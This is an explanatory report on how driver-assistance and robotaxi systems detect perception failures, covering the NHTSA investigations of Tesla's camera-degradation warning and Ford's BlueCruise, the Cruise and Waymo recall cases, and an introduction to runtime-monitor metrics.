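By then the agency had identified limits in how BlueCruise detected stationary vehicles, according to IoT World Today's *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech*. These included possible false detections of stationary objects at long range when the car was travelling above 62 mph, and weaker performance in poor light. The first matches the reason Ford gave the NTSB for its cruise-control rule, although the NTSB puts the rule's threshold at 65 mph.

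In June 2025, NHTSA sent Ford a detailed request for information, *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), which lists four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, two of them fatal. The agency also asked for internal documents on the crashes, the development of BlueCruise and any changes to its software, according to TechCrunch's *Feds question Ford in hands-free driving investigation*. Ford told TechCrunch that it was working with NHTSA to support the investigation. At that point the agency was still gathering evidence and had not asked for a recall.

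## Tesla's warning system for degraded camera vision

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone. It includes a program that checks whether glare, fog or dust has spoiled the cameras' view and, if so, warns the driver. NHTSA calls this program the degradation detection system. It is a runtime monitor, meaning software that checks during driving whether perception can be trusted.

NHTSA has been investigating the system since October 2024. In the crashes it has reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only just before impact. The investigation covers millions of cars, so it is the closest existing equivalent to a field test of a runtime monitor on public roads. However, because NHTSA is studying crashes, it doesn't see the cases where a warning prevented one.

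### The move to cameras alone

In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping the forward radar in favor of Tesla Vision, which uses only cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company developed the degradation detection system as part of that move and sent it to new and existing cars by software update. The cars under investigation go back to the 2016 model year, so some were built with radar, but NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras.

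Tesla had good reason to add such a monitor at that point. Visible light has a wavelength of about 0.0005 millimetres, much smaller than a typical fog droplet, and fog and dust scatter it heavily. A typical car radar works at 77 GHz, where the waves are about 4 millimetres long and pass through fog and dust with little loss. Low sun does not dazzle radar. A car with both sensors may therefore keep track of the vehicle ahead when the camera images are poor. With cameras alone, the software has to detect that the images are poor and get the driver to take over.

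NHTSA commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to study what happens when sensors deteriorate. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) imitated road grime, bad repairs and other lasting damage, then tested a car's driver assistance with the degraded sensors. Sometimes a feature shut down, sometimes it kept running but performed worse, and sometimes nothing changed. The outcome depended on how the system processed the degraded signals and how far one sensor could make up for another. A degradation monitor is meant to prevent a feature from continuing to run while performing worse. The study did not cover glare or fog, which come and go within a single trip.

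Tesla removed radar from its cars against the advice of its own engineers, who warned that the environment could interfere with cameras, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

### When sensors disagree

Musk has defended the change by arguing that different kinds of sensor can contradict each other. If the radar detects an obstacle but the cameras show a clear road, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice means braking for a bridge or driving into a lorry. On this view, engineers should concentrate on the more precise sensor. Musk has called self-driving systems built around other sensors "doomed", according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Nhtsa tesla full self driving investigation crashes* (2024). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, instead combines cameras, radar and lidar.

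A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 2% of hazards and report a false hazard in 1% of checks on an empty road, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Hazards missed | False alarms on an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2% | 1% |
| Brake only if both report a hazard | 4% | 0.01% |
| Brake if either reports a hazard | 0.04% | 2% |

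Adding radar to a camera makes either missed obstacles or false alarms rarer and the other more common, depending on how the designers combine the two sensors. The automatic braking on the Tesla that crashed at Williston required both sensors to agree, at least for objects it had not classified.

But when two sensors disagree about whether something is in the road, the software can slow the car or alert the driver without determining which sensor is wrong. In the example, the radar would detect 98% of the hazards the camera missed. Removing the radar eliminates the disagreements, but the camera still misses the same 2% of hazards. The radar would be most useful in glare or fog, where the camera would miss many more hazards and the radar would work about as well as before.

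This reply depends on the radar's quality. If the radar produces a false echo at every bridge, the two sensors will constantly disagree and drivers will learn to ignore the alert. Musk later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would beat cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. The source for this message is second-hand, a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting in 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

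The crashes don't settle the argument over radar. The Ford in Philadelphia had five radars and a camera and still hit a stopped car at 72 mph. Removing radar didn't rid Teslas of phantom braking either, since NHTSA opened an investigation into the problem in 2022 that covered cars from the model years when Tesla made the change. A proper test would compare similar Teslas with and without radar on the same roads in the same weather, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published one.

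### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. The causes of the poor visibility included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one crash, on 28 November 2023, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The car in the fatal crash was a Model Y, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla Model Y pedestrian fatality crash probed for FSD performance* (2024).

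By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, and the number of deaths was still one. Its investigation documents do not break the crashes down by condition or trace what the cameras detected second by second, as the NTSB did for the Tempe and Culver City crashes. They define reduced visibility fairly narrowly, as something the car cannot clear for itself. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) explains that a car can handle ordinary rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights.

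NHTSA's main observation about these crashes is that the system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired its visibility", or gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. The agency gives no count of either failure, although they call for different fixes. A detector that never registered the fog needs better inputs or better training, while one that registered it but alerted the driver late may only need a lower threshold.

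A late alert does little good at highway speed. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second, so a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 118 metres to stop. The alert therefore has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, and earlier if the driver has been looking at a phone.

A visibility monitor should have more time than that, because it does not have to detect the obstacle. Fog can last for miles, so an alert at its edge could come long before there was anything to hit. Sudden glare or dust can leave less time for a warning. A car can come over a crest into low sun with another vehicle close ahead, and a dust cloud may hide a stopped vehicle inside it. NHTSA has not published how long the cameras' view had been poor before each crash, so it is unclear how many of the nine crashes left little time for a warning.

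Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the monitor again either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver in time. In each of these additional crashes, NHTSA says, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The agency does not say how many there were, and it does not say the same about the original nine.

When FSD loses the vehicle ahead and the warning also fails, the two failures are probably related. The monitor presumably works from the same images as the rest of FSD, since FSD has no other view of the road. A completely white image is easy to recognise as faulty. Thin haze is harder to recognise, and so is glare that covers only the vehicle ahead, because the rest of the image may still look like an ordinary road. The perception model may then miss the vehicle altogether, in which case the vehicle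 has no confidence score that could drop.

A warning system has a better chance of catching the failure when FSD loses track of a vehicle than when it never detects one. A car 40 metres ahead does not suddenly disappear, so a track that ends abruptly in the middle of the lane is evidence that something has gone wrong. NHTSA has not published how many of the crashes were of each type.

### An updated detector and three of the nine crashes

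Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, although NHTSA gives only the dates. The seven-month gap does not prove that the report was late, because the deadline ran from the day Tesla learned of a crash. NHTSA has since begun to audit Tesla's reporting. Its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) cites numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes.

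Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed at the time. This is the only public figure for how well the new detector might work, and it commits the company to very little. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have been warned five seconds earlier, or half a second earlier, or that the car would have hit something at a slightly lower speed. It does not imply that the update would have prevented the crash, and "may" allows that it would have made no difference even in these three.

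Uber's claim about its re-run of the Tempe crash was more definite, since it gave the distance at which the new software detected Elaine Herzberg and when it began to brake. Tesla may have done something similar with its camera recordings, but neither the company nor NHTSA has published the method.

Electrek takes the estimate as an acknowledgement that the fix would not have helped in most of the crashes. That is the natural reading, but Tesla may have lacked the data to judge some of the other six. It told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting, so some relevant crashes may be uncounted.

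Nine crashes are also too few to give a success rate. For three out of nine, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 70%, and even that assumes the crashes were a random sample of dangerous encounters with glare, fog and dust. They were not, since every one ended in a collision. The estimate does not cover how often the new detector would go off when the view was clear.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The agency also changed the alleged defect, which in 2024 was that the system's engineering controls did not react appropriately to poor visibility, to a failure of the degradation detection system to detect the problem and warn the driver.

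In its opening document for the new stage, NHTSA says its concern covers the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", but also that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Its concern about the updated version must therefore rest on something other than fleet-wide performance records, perhaps Tesla's own estimate. The agency planned to examine six more recent incidents, which could give better evidence if some of the cars involved had the new software.

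Tesla has also announced a remedy that would improve the images instead of the warning. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Tesla has not published a full technical description, but the general idea is familiar from photography. A camera's sensor measures light in fine steps, often 4,096 or more, and ordinary processing reduces these to the 256 levels of a standard image, which can erase detail in very bright areas. A neural network that uses the raw measurements keeps that detail.

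This could plausibly help with moderate glare, but it cannot recover anything from parts of the image where the sensor received more light than it can measure. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, which may reduce contrast too much for any processing to restore it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had the feature.

### NHTSA's questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests show what NHTSA would need to know to judge whether the monitor works. They are questions, so anything their wording assumes is not a finding.

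Tesla originally had until 12 August to reply. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The table lists the requests most relevant to the detector.

| Request | What NHTSA asked for | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Messages, reports and test records connected with a document titled "Radar Saves Us" | 23 September |
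| 7 | The conditions the system can and cannot recognise, and the time it takes to recognise them, alert the driver and disengage | 12 August |
| 9 | Details of each crash, including the updates installed and the time between the last visibility alert and impact | 23 September |
| 13 | Every alert to the driver, with the confidence value that triggers it | 23 September |
| 14 | The reasons for changing an alert from red to yellow and removing its chime | 12 August |
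| 15 | Training data, thresholds and error counts for "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" | 12 August |
| 16 | Changes meant to reduce false detections and unneeded braking in poor visibility, and any trade-offs | 23 September |

In request 13, NHTSA asks for the "decision threshold on the confidence value" behind each alert. This implies that an alert goes off when some value crosses a threshold, but doesn't specify which value. It might be the perception model's confidence in the objects it has detected, which would make Tesla's system a confidence monitor. Or it might be the detector's own score for how degraded the view is, which should rise in fog whether or not there is anything in the road. NHTSA evidently did not assume an answer, since in request 7 it asks how the system identifies an obscured view and gives both "confidence scores" and "sensor status monitoring"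 as examples.

In Request 7, NHTSA also asks about each part of the delay, including how long the system takes to recognise a condition after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when the alert sounds, and how much time the driver has before FSD switches off. The detector would be at fault if most of the delay came before recognition, but if the system recognised fog quickly and then waited, the cause would be a design decision, like the one-second delay in braking built into Uber's software.

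#### Two failsafes and their errors

Tesla has not publicly explained what "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" are. NHTSA asks for the training, validation and test data for each, along with a classification threshold, which suggests that both are programs trained on example images. The word "Legacy" suggests that the first is the original detector. In Request 9, NHTSA treats the Ranker as an update that a crashed car may or may not have had, so it could be the update Tesla began in June 2024. These are inferences from the wording of NHTSA's letter, and Tesla's answers might prove them wrong.

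NHTSA asks how many training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for counts of true positives (alarms when the view was degraded), false positives (alarms when the view was good), true negatives (good views with no alarm) and false negatives (degraded views with no alarm). It needs all four counts because a developer can make any one of them look good by moving the alarm threshold.

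In an invented example, a car is driven for 10,000 minutes, 100 of them in dangerous glare. A sensitive detector might catch 90 of those 100 minutes but also give false alarms in 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 minutes, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. Raising its threshold might reduce the false alarms to 50 minutes, which drivers would find much less annoying, but the detector might then catch only 60 of the dangerous minutes and miss four times as many as before. Any detector of this kind has this trade-off, and Tesla is asked in request 16 whether its efforts to reduce false positives since April 2023 have made the system miss more dangerous conditions.

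NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds because of photon counting. If engineers expect the new processing to work better in glare, they may reasonably set the detector to allow more glare before it triggers a warning. But if they overestimate the improvement, drivers would get fewer warnings while the system's perception would be little better.

#### The yellow alert

According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on safety. Tesla may have found that the earlier alert went off too often or led drivers to take over unnecessarily, but neither explanation is on record.

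The change could matter even if the detector worked perfectly. Drivers will see a silent message only if they look at the screen, and many of the drivers in the Autopilot and BlueCruise crashes were looking at something else. The change cannot have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023, before the update. The letter doesn't give the month of the update, so we don't know whether Tesla softened the alert before or after it started to improve the detector.

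In its first request, in November 2024, NHTSA asked how each alert managed the confidence that the system conveyed to the driver. In the 2026 letter, it extended the question to advertising, listing 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asking whether each implies more capability than FSD has. One reads "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to take over when the road is no longer visible, even if the system sounds an alert.

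#### "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla gave NHTSA the document with this title in reply to the agency's first information request. NHTSA writes that the document "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The agency has asked Tesla for internal messages about why it wrote the document, the tests behind it and its connection with any design change.

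快科技 goes further and suggests that Tesla may have known all along that removing the radar was risky. The document's title fits that reading but is weak evidence for it. The document could be an engineer's case for bringing radar back, a list of incidents in which radar would have helped, or a proposal that Tesla tested and rejected. If it dates from 2024, it would show what Tesla had learned from three years of driving on cameras alone, not what the company knew in 2021.

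### Tesla's answers and the state of the investigation

No public version of Tesla's answers appears to be available, and the company's earlier conduct suggests that most of them will stay confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of its first set of answers "in perpetuity". It argued that publication would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. A later response was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla made a similar request in December 2025 for data on 22 reported incidents and, nine days before the upgrade, made another for data on eight incidents.

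In a separate case, a federal judge has since accepted part of the competition argument. The Washington Post had sued for Tesla's crash records, and the judge ruled that the company's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions qualify as confidential, according to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026). Without the software versions, outsiders cannot tell whether a car that crashed in fog had the old detector or the new one.

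The engineering analysis appears to be still open in December 2026, with no recall or closure announced, but NHTSA has not recently confirmed its status publicly. According to Electrek, the agency typically completes this stage within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027. NHTSA can compare Tesla's system with other manufacturers' and run its own tests. A test in controlled fog or low sun could measure how many seconds pass between the loss of a usable view and the first alert, without depending on Tesla's data.

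## Driverless taxis that misread a bus, a towed truck, a pole and a pedestrian

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, have both run driverless taxis. Their cars combined lidar, radar and cameras, so they had the overlapping sensors that Tesla removed. Between March 2023 and May 2024, these cars still hit a city bus, a towed pickup truck, a utility pole and a pedestrian. In all four cases, the software detected the object before the collision but then misjudged how it would move, how much it mattered or what kind of collision had happened.

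Most of the evidence comes from the companies, mainly from the recall reports they filed with NHTSA. The report form has a line for any warning that can occur before the defect causes harm, and both companies left it as "not reported" in every report. We can infer little from this, because the line seems meant for signs a driver would notice, such as a noise or a dashboard light, and these cars had no drivers.

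### The bus and the towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of a bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with a flexible joint between its front and rear sections. When it pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, the car's software registered both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and the bus then slowed down.

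According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the software had recognised that the bus could bend and predicted that its rear would follow its front. After losing sight of the front section, it kept predicting that section's movement and wrongly took it to be still moving forward. The car reacted to this prediction instead of the actual movement of the rear section, which it could see, and braked too late. Cruise's software relied too heavily on earlier observations of something it could no longer see, whereas Uber's software in Tempe had made wrong predictions partly because it discarded an object's past positions.

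The rear of the bus was directly ahead, so evidence against the prediction must have been building up. Suppose the bus braked at 2 m/s² while the software expected it to hold its speed. The rear would have been 25 centimetres short of its predicted position after half a second, and one metre short after a second. Lidar can measure much smaller differences. Cruise does not mention whether the software compared its forecast with the bus's position, or whether its confidence fell before the car began to brake.

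In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise traced the fault to software it had released on 12 January. It updated the whole fleet within two days of the crash and recalled the earlier versions, which had been running on 300 systems. Cruise said its tests showed that the problem would not recur, but did not say what the update changed.

Cruise called the problem exceptionally rare, citing simulations and the absence of any similar collision in more than a million driverless miles. But only the miles driven since 12 January are relevant, because earlier software did not have the fault, and Cruise did not say how many miles that was.

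Waymo's cars made a similar mistake in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared center turn lane, with the pickup angled into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car in that lane came up from behind and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

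According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup was facing backwards, and its front wheels, on the rearmost axle, were turned to one side. This kept it at an angle to the tow truck and prevented it from following directly behind. Waymo concluded that its software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion" of a vehicle in that position. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, more firmly blamed the Phoenix crashes on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*.

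Waymo has not published the path its software predicted. Towed vehicles normally follow in line, so the software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck and leave the lane clear. If so, the prediction was wrong for as long as the pickup stayed out at an angle, and the word "persistent" suggests this lasted some time. Waymo does not mention any sign of uncertainty in either car's software.

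The car in the second collision approached minutes later, using its own sensors, and apparently made the same error. Because both cars ran the same software, the second was not an independent check on the first, and Waymo does not mention the first car sending the second any warning. The company updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January, again without describing what the new software did differently.

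### The utility pole, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions, all of which had to hold for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
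- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A driverless car needs something like that to avoid braking for every plastic bag and overhanging twig. The software must have detected the pole in order to score it, but whether it misclassified the pole is unclear, because the published account does not give the pole's label.

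A low damage score is different from low confidence. The software could have labelled the object "pole" with 0.99 confidence and still treated it as harmless, and a confidence monitor would then not have flagged anything. Waymo has not published confidence scores for the pole or mentioned any hesitation before impact.

Waymo changed both the software and the map, and all 672 affected vehicles had both updates by 6 June. The software update corrected the error behind the low score, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. Waymo also added hard road edges to the map between poles and the drivable surface. These could keep a car away from a pole even if the software scored the pole wrongly, but only where Waymo had mapped the edge correctly.

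Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into collisions between Waymo's vehicles and gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency cited seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them.

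Hitting a chain and hitting a closed gate are quite different failures. A system could plausibly miss a chain across a road. At 30 metres, lidar beams 0.1 degrees apart are about 5 centimetres apart, so few of them may touch a chain one centimetre thick. A closed gate is much larger, and a system that drives into one may well have detected it but predicted that it would open, or scored it as unimportant. Waymo does not say how many of the 16 collisions were of each type, so nobody outside the company can tell how many involved a detection, and therefore a score that a monitor could check.

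Waymo said it had already identified the problem when NHTSA began its investigation. It released the final software update on 7 November 2024, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. The company said the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gave no figure. The recall followed in May 2025 and covered 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation that July, citing the recalls over the pole and the barriers, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

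The update did not prevent every collision. In the same month, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then moved forward at about 2 mph and touched it, according to a republished *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car evidently detected the barrier, or something else there, since it stopped. The report does not explain why it then moved forward.

### The pedestrian in San Francisco

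Shortly before 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal. She walked across the lane of an oncoming Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where opposing traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 6 metres. She was seriously injured. The Nissan's driver fled.

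Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's report in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who had criticised Tesla's Autopilot remedy, combined its scattered timelines into one. The main events, taken from Exponent and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, were these:

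| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.8 | – | Predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −2.0 | – | Software drops her track, then detects her only intermittently |
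| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.41 | – | Software predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Cruise car hits her; software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | – | Car starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | – | Left front wheel spins and traction control acts |
| 5.8 | – | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
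| 8.8 | 0 | Car comes to rest |

#### Before the impact

The car's perception was accurate until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The software first detected her 38 seconds before the car itself hit her, and it labelled and tracked her correctly. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet. But it only checked whether either of them would get in the car's way, not whether they might collide with each other. Exponent listed this as a contributing factor.

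After the first collision the pedestrian tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and the software lost track of her. Koopman describes the car as acting as if it had "forgotten" a person who had just been hit a few feet away. It eventually braked because it detected that the space ahead was occupied, though it could not reliably identify what was there. Cruise's design was more cautious than Uber's in this respect, because it treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person.

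Whether the car could have avoided her is disputed. Exponent calculated that the software would have had to command braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in the lane. It concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman points out that, by the same calculation, the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

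Koopman's version sets a demanding standard, because braking at that exact moment would have required the software to react instantly. But Exponent's conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own timeline. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left 2.1 seconds to start braking. That is a short time for a surprised human at night, who typically needs two to three seconds to react, but a long time for a computer that had both road users in view. A car programmed to brake whenever it detects a collision beside it would probably have stopped before reaching her.

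#### The wrong type of impact

The dragging had a separate cause. After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, the point of impact and the severity. It worked out the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so low and close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, in view. The software placed her beside the car, registered a side impact and chose to pull over.

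Even then the car should not have moved, since it was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

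The error was in the pedestrian's position, and better labelling would not have prevented the car's response after the impact. Exponent found that the on-and-off classification of the pedestrian made no difference to that response, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would treat a person. A monitor that watched only the confidence of the label "pedestrian" would not have checked her position, though it might have raised an alarm earlier, when the tracking became intermittent.

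#### Signs of error and what stopped the car

This is the only one of the four crashes for which detailed public evidence shows signs of error early enough to act on. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, then lost track of her next to another car that had just hit her. An unidentified object then appeared in the road nearby. After the taxi hit her, her feet and lower legs stayed in view of its left side camera, and the software briefly detected them but did not label or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

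Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, and the NTSB had similarly found no logged faults in Tempe. Cruise redacted much of the material on perception, so the published account does not show how much confidence the software assigned to its conclusion that the impact had come from the side.

A monitor that checked the wheels eventually stopped the car. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, which made the left front wheel spin. Two seconds later, the accumulated difference between the left rear wheel and the others put the car into a "degraded state" that required it to stop, although the software still had not recognised that anyone was underneath. The car came to rest after a further three seconds. The monitor limited the harm from the perception error without identifying the error. Without this check, the car might have dragged her for up to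 30 metres, according to Koopman.

Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 systems and said that the update would have kept the car stationary after its first stop (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). The update did not address the failure to anticipate the first collision or the loss of tracking after it.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) also estimates that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions happened once per 100 million miles, the chance of at least one by then would have been about 5%, compared with about 39% at once per 10 million. One crash is not enough to establish the rate, but it fits the higher end of Cruise's range better.

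### Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. One of its stated reasons was that Cruise had not told it, at a meeting the day after the crash, that the car had moved again and dragged the pedestrian.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and did not point out the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had left out the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found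 no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead them.

That last finding deserves some caution because the firm did not interview the regulators. Smith, the law professor who had commented on the Tempe crash, also noted that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors', although both companies were the firm's clients (Smith, 2024).

The failure to disclose matters for how far to trust company accounts of perception errors in general, though it doesn't explain why the software registered a side impact. On the night of the crash, Cruise's press team drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, not yet knowing this was wrong. The correct version became public because investigators eventually had the full video and the car's logs. For the bus, the pickup and the pole, the public has only the companies' summaries.

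### Later Waymo recalls

Waymo has issued several more recalls since the one over gates and chains. These were for failures to obey signals and closures, and the public accounts describe what the cars did but don't identify a perception error.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because it could let them pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, according to *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025). In the incident that prompted NHTSA to investigate, the car stopped for the bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. The fix may not have worked. NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

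Waymo's cars also drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways nine days later (Waymo, 2026). In November, California barred its cars from freeways, and within days the company filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The two recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software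 recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Cars stopped correctly for the school bus, the police signals and the barrier arm in Los Angeles, then moved off too soon. The sensors had presumably detected something that required a stop, and the software later either interpreted it differently or treated the wait as long enough. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has disclosed which happened, or whether the software's confidence fell before the cars moved.

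## How runtime monitors work and how well they detect perception errors

A runtime monitor computes a quantity that tends to correlate with perception errors, such as how much two sensors disagree, and raises an alarm when that quantity crosses a threshold. It uses this indirect measure because, during driving, the system's output cannot be checked against what is actually on the road. Six kinds of monitor are common in research.

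| What the monitor uses | Rule for an alarm | Errors it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | The highest or average score is too low | Doubtful labels and weak detections |
| Several models, or repeated runs of one | The outputs differ too much | Objects that the models label or place differently |
| The image itself | The image is too unlike the training data, or too degraded | None directly, only conditions that make errors likelier |
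| Earlier frames | A label changes too often, or an object is too far from its predicted position | Unstable labels, lost tracks and wrong predictions |
| A second sensor | One sensor detects something that the other does not | Objects that only one sensor misses |
| A second network | Its estimate of the chance of a missed object is too high | Misses that resemble those in its training data |

Researchers test monitors on recorded drives in which people have marked the real objects. Each recording is made up of frames, which are single camera images or lidar scans. The detection rate is the share of frames with an error in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free frames in which it raises one. Making a monitor more sensitive raises both rates.

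AUROC summarises a monitor's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor gives a higher alarm value to a random frame with an error than to a random frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the highest confidence score in a frame is below a threshold. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this rule on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 drives lasting 20 seconds each. It counted a frame as an error if a lidar detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A road user counted as missed if there was no detection with the right label within 3 metres. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained an error.

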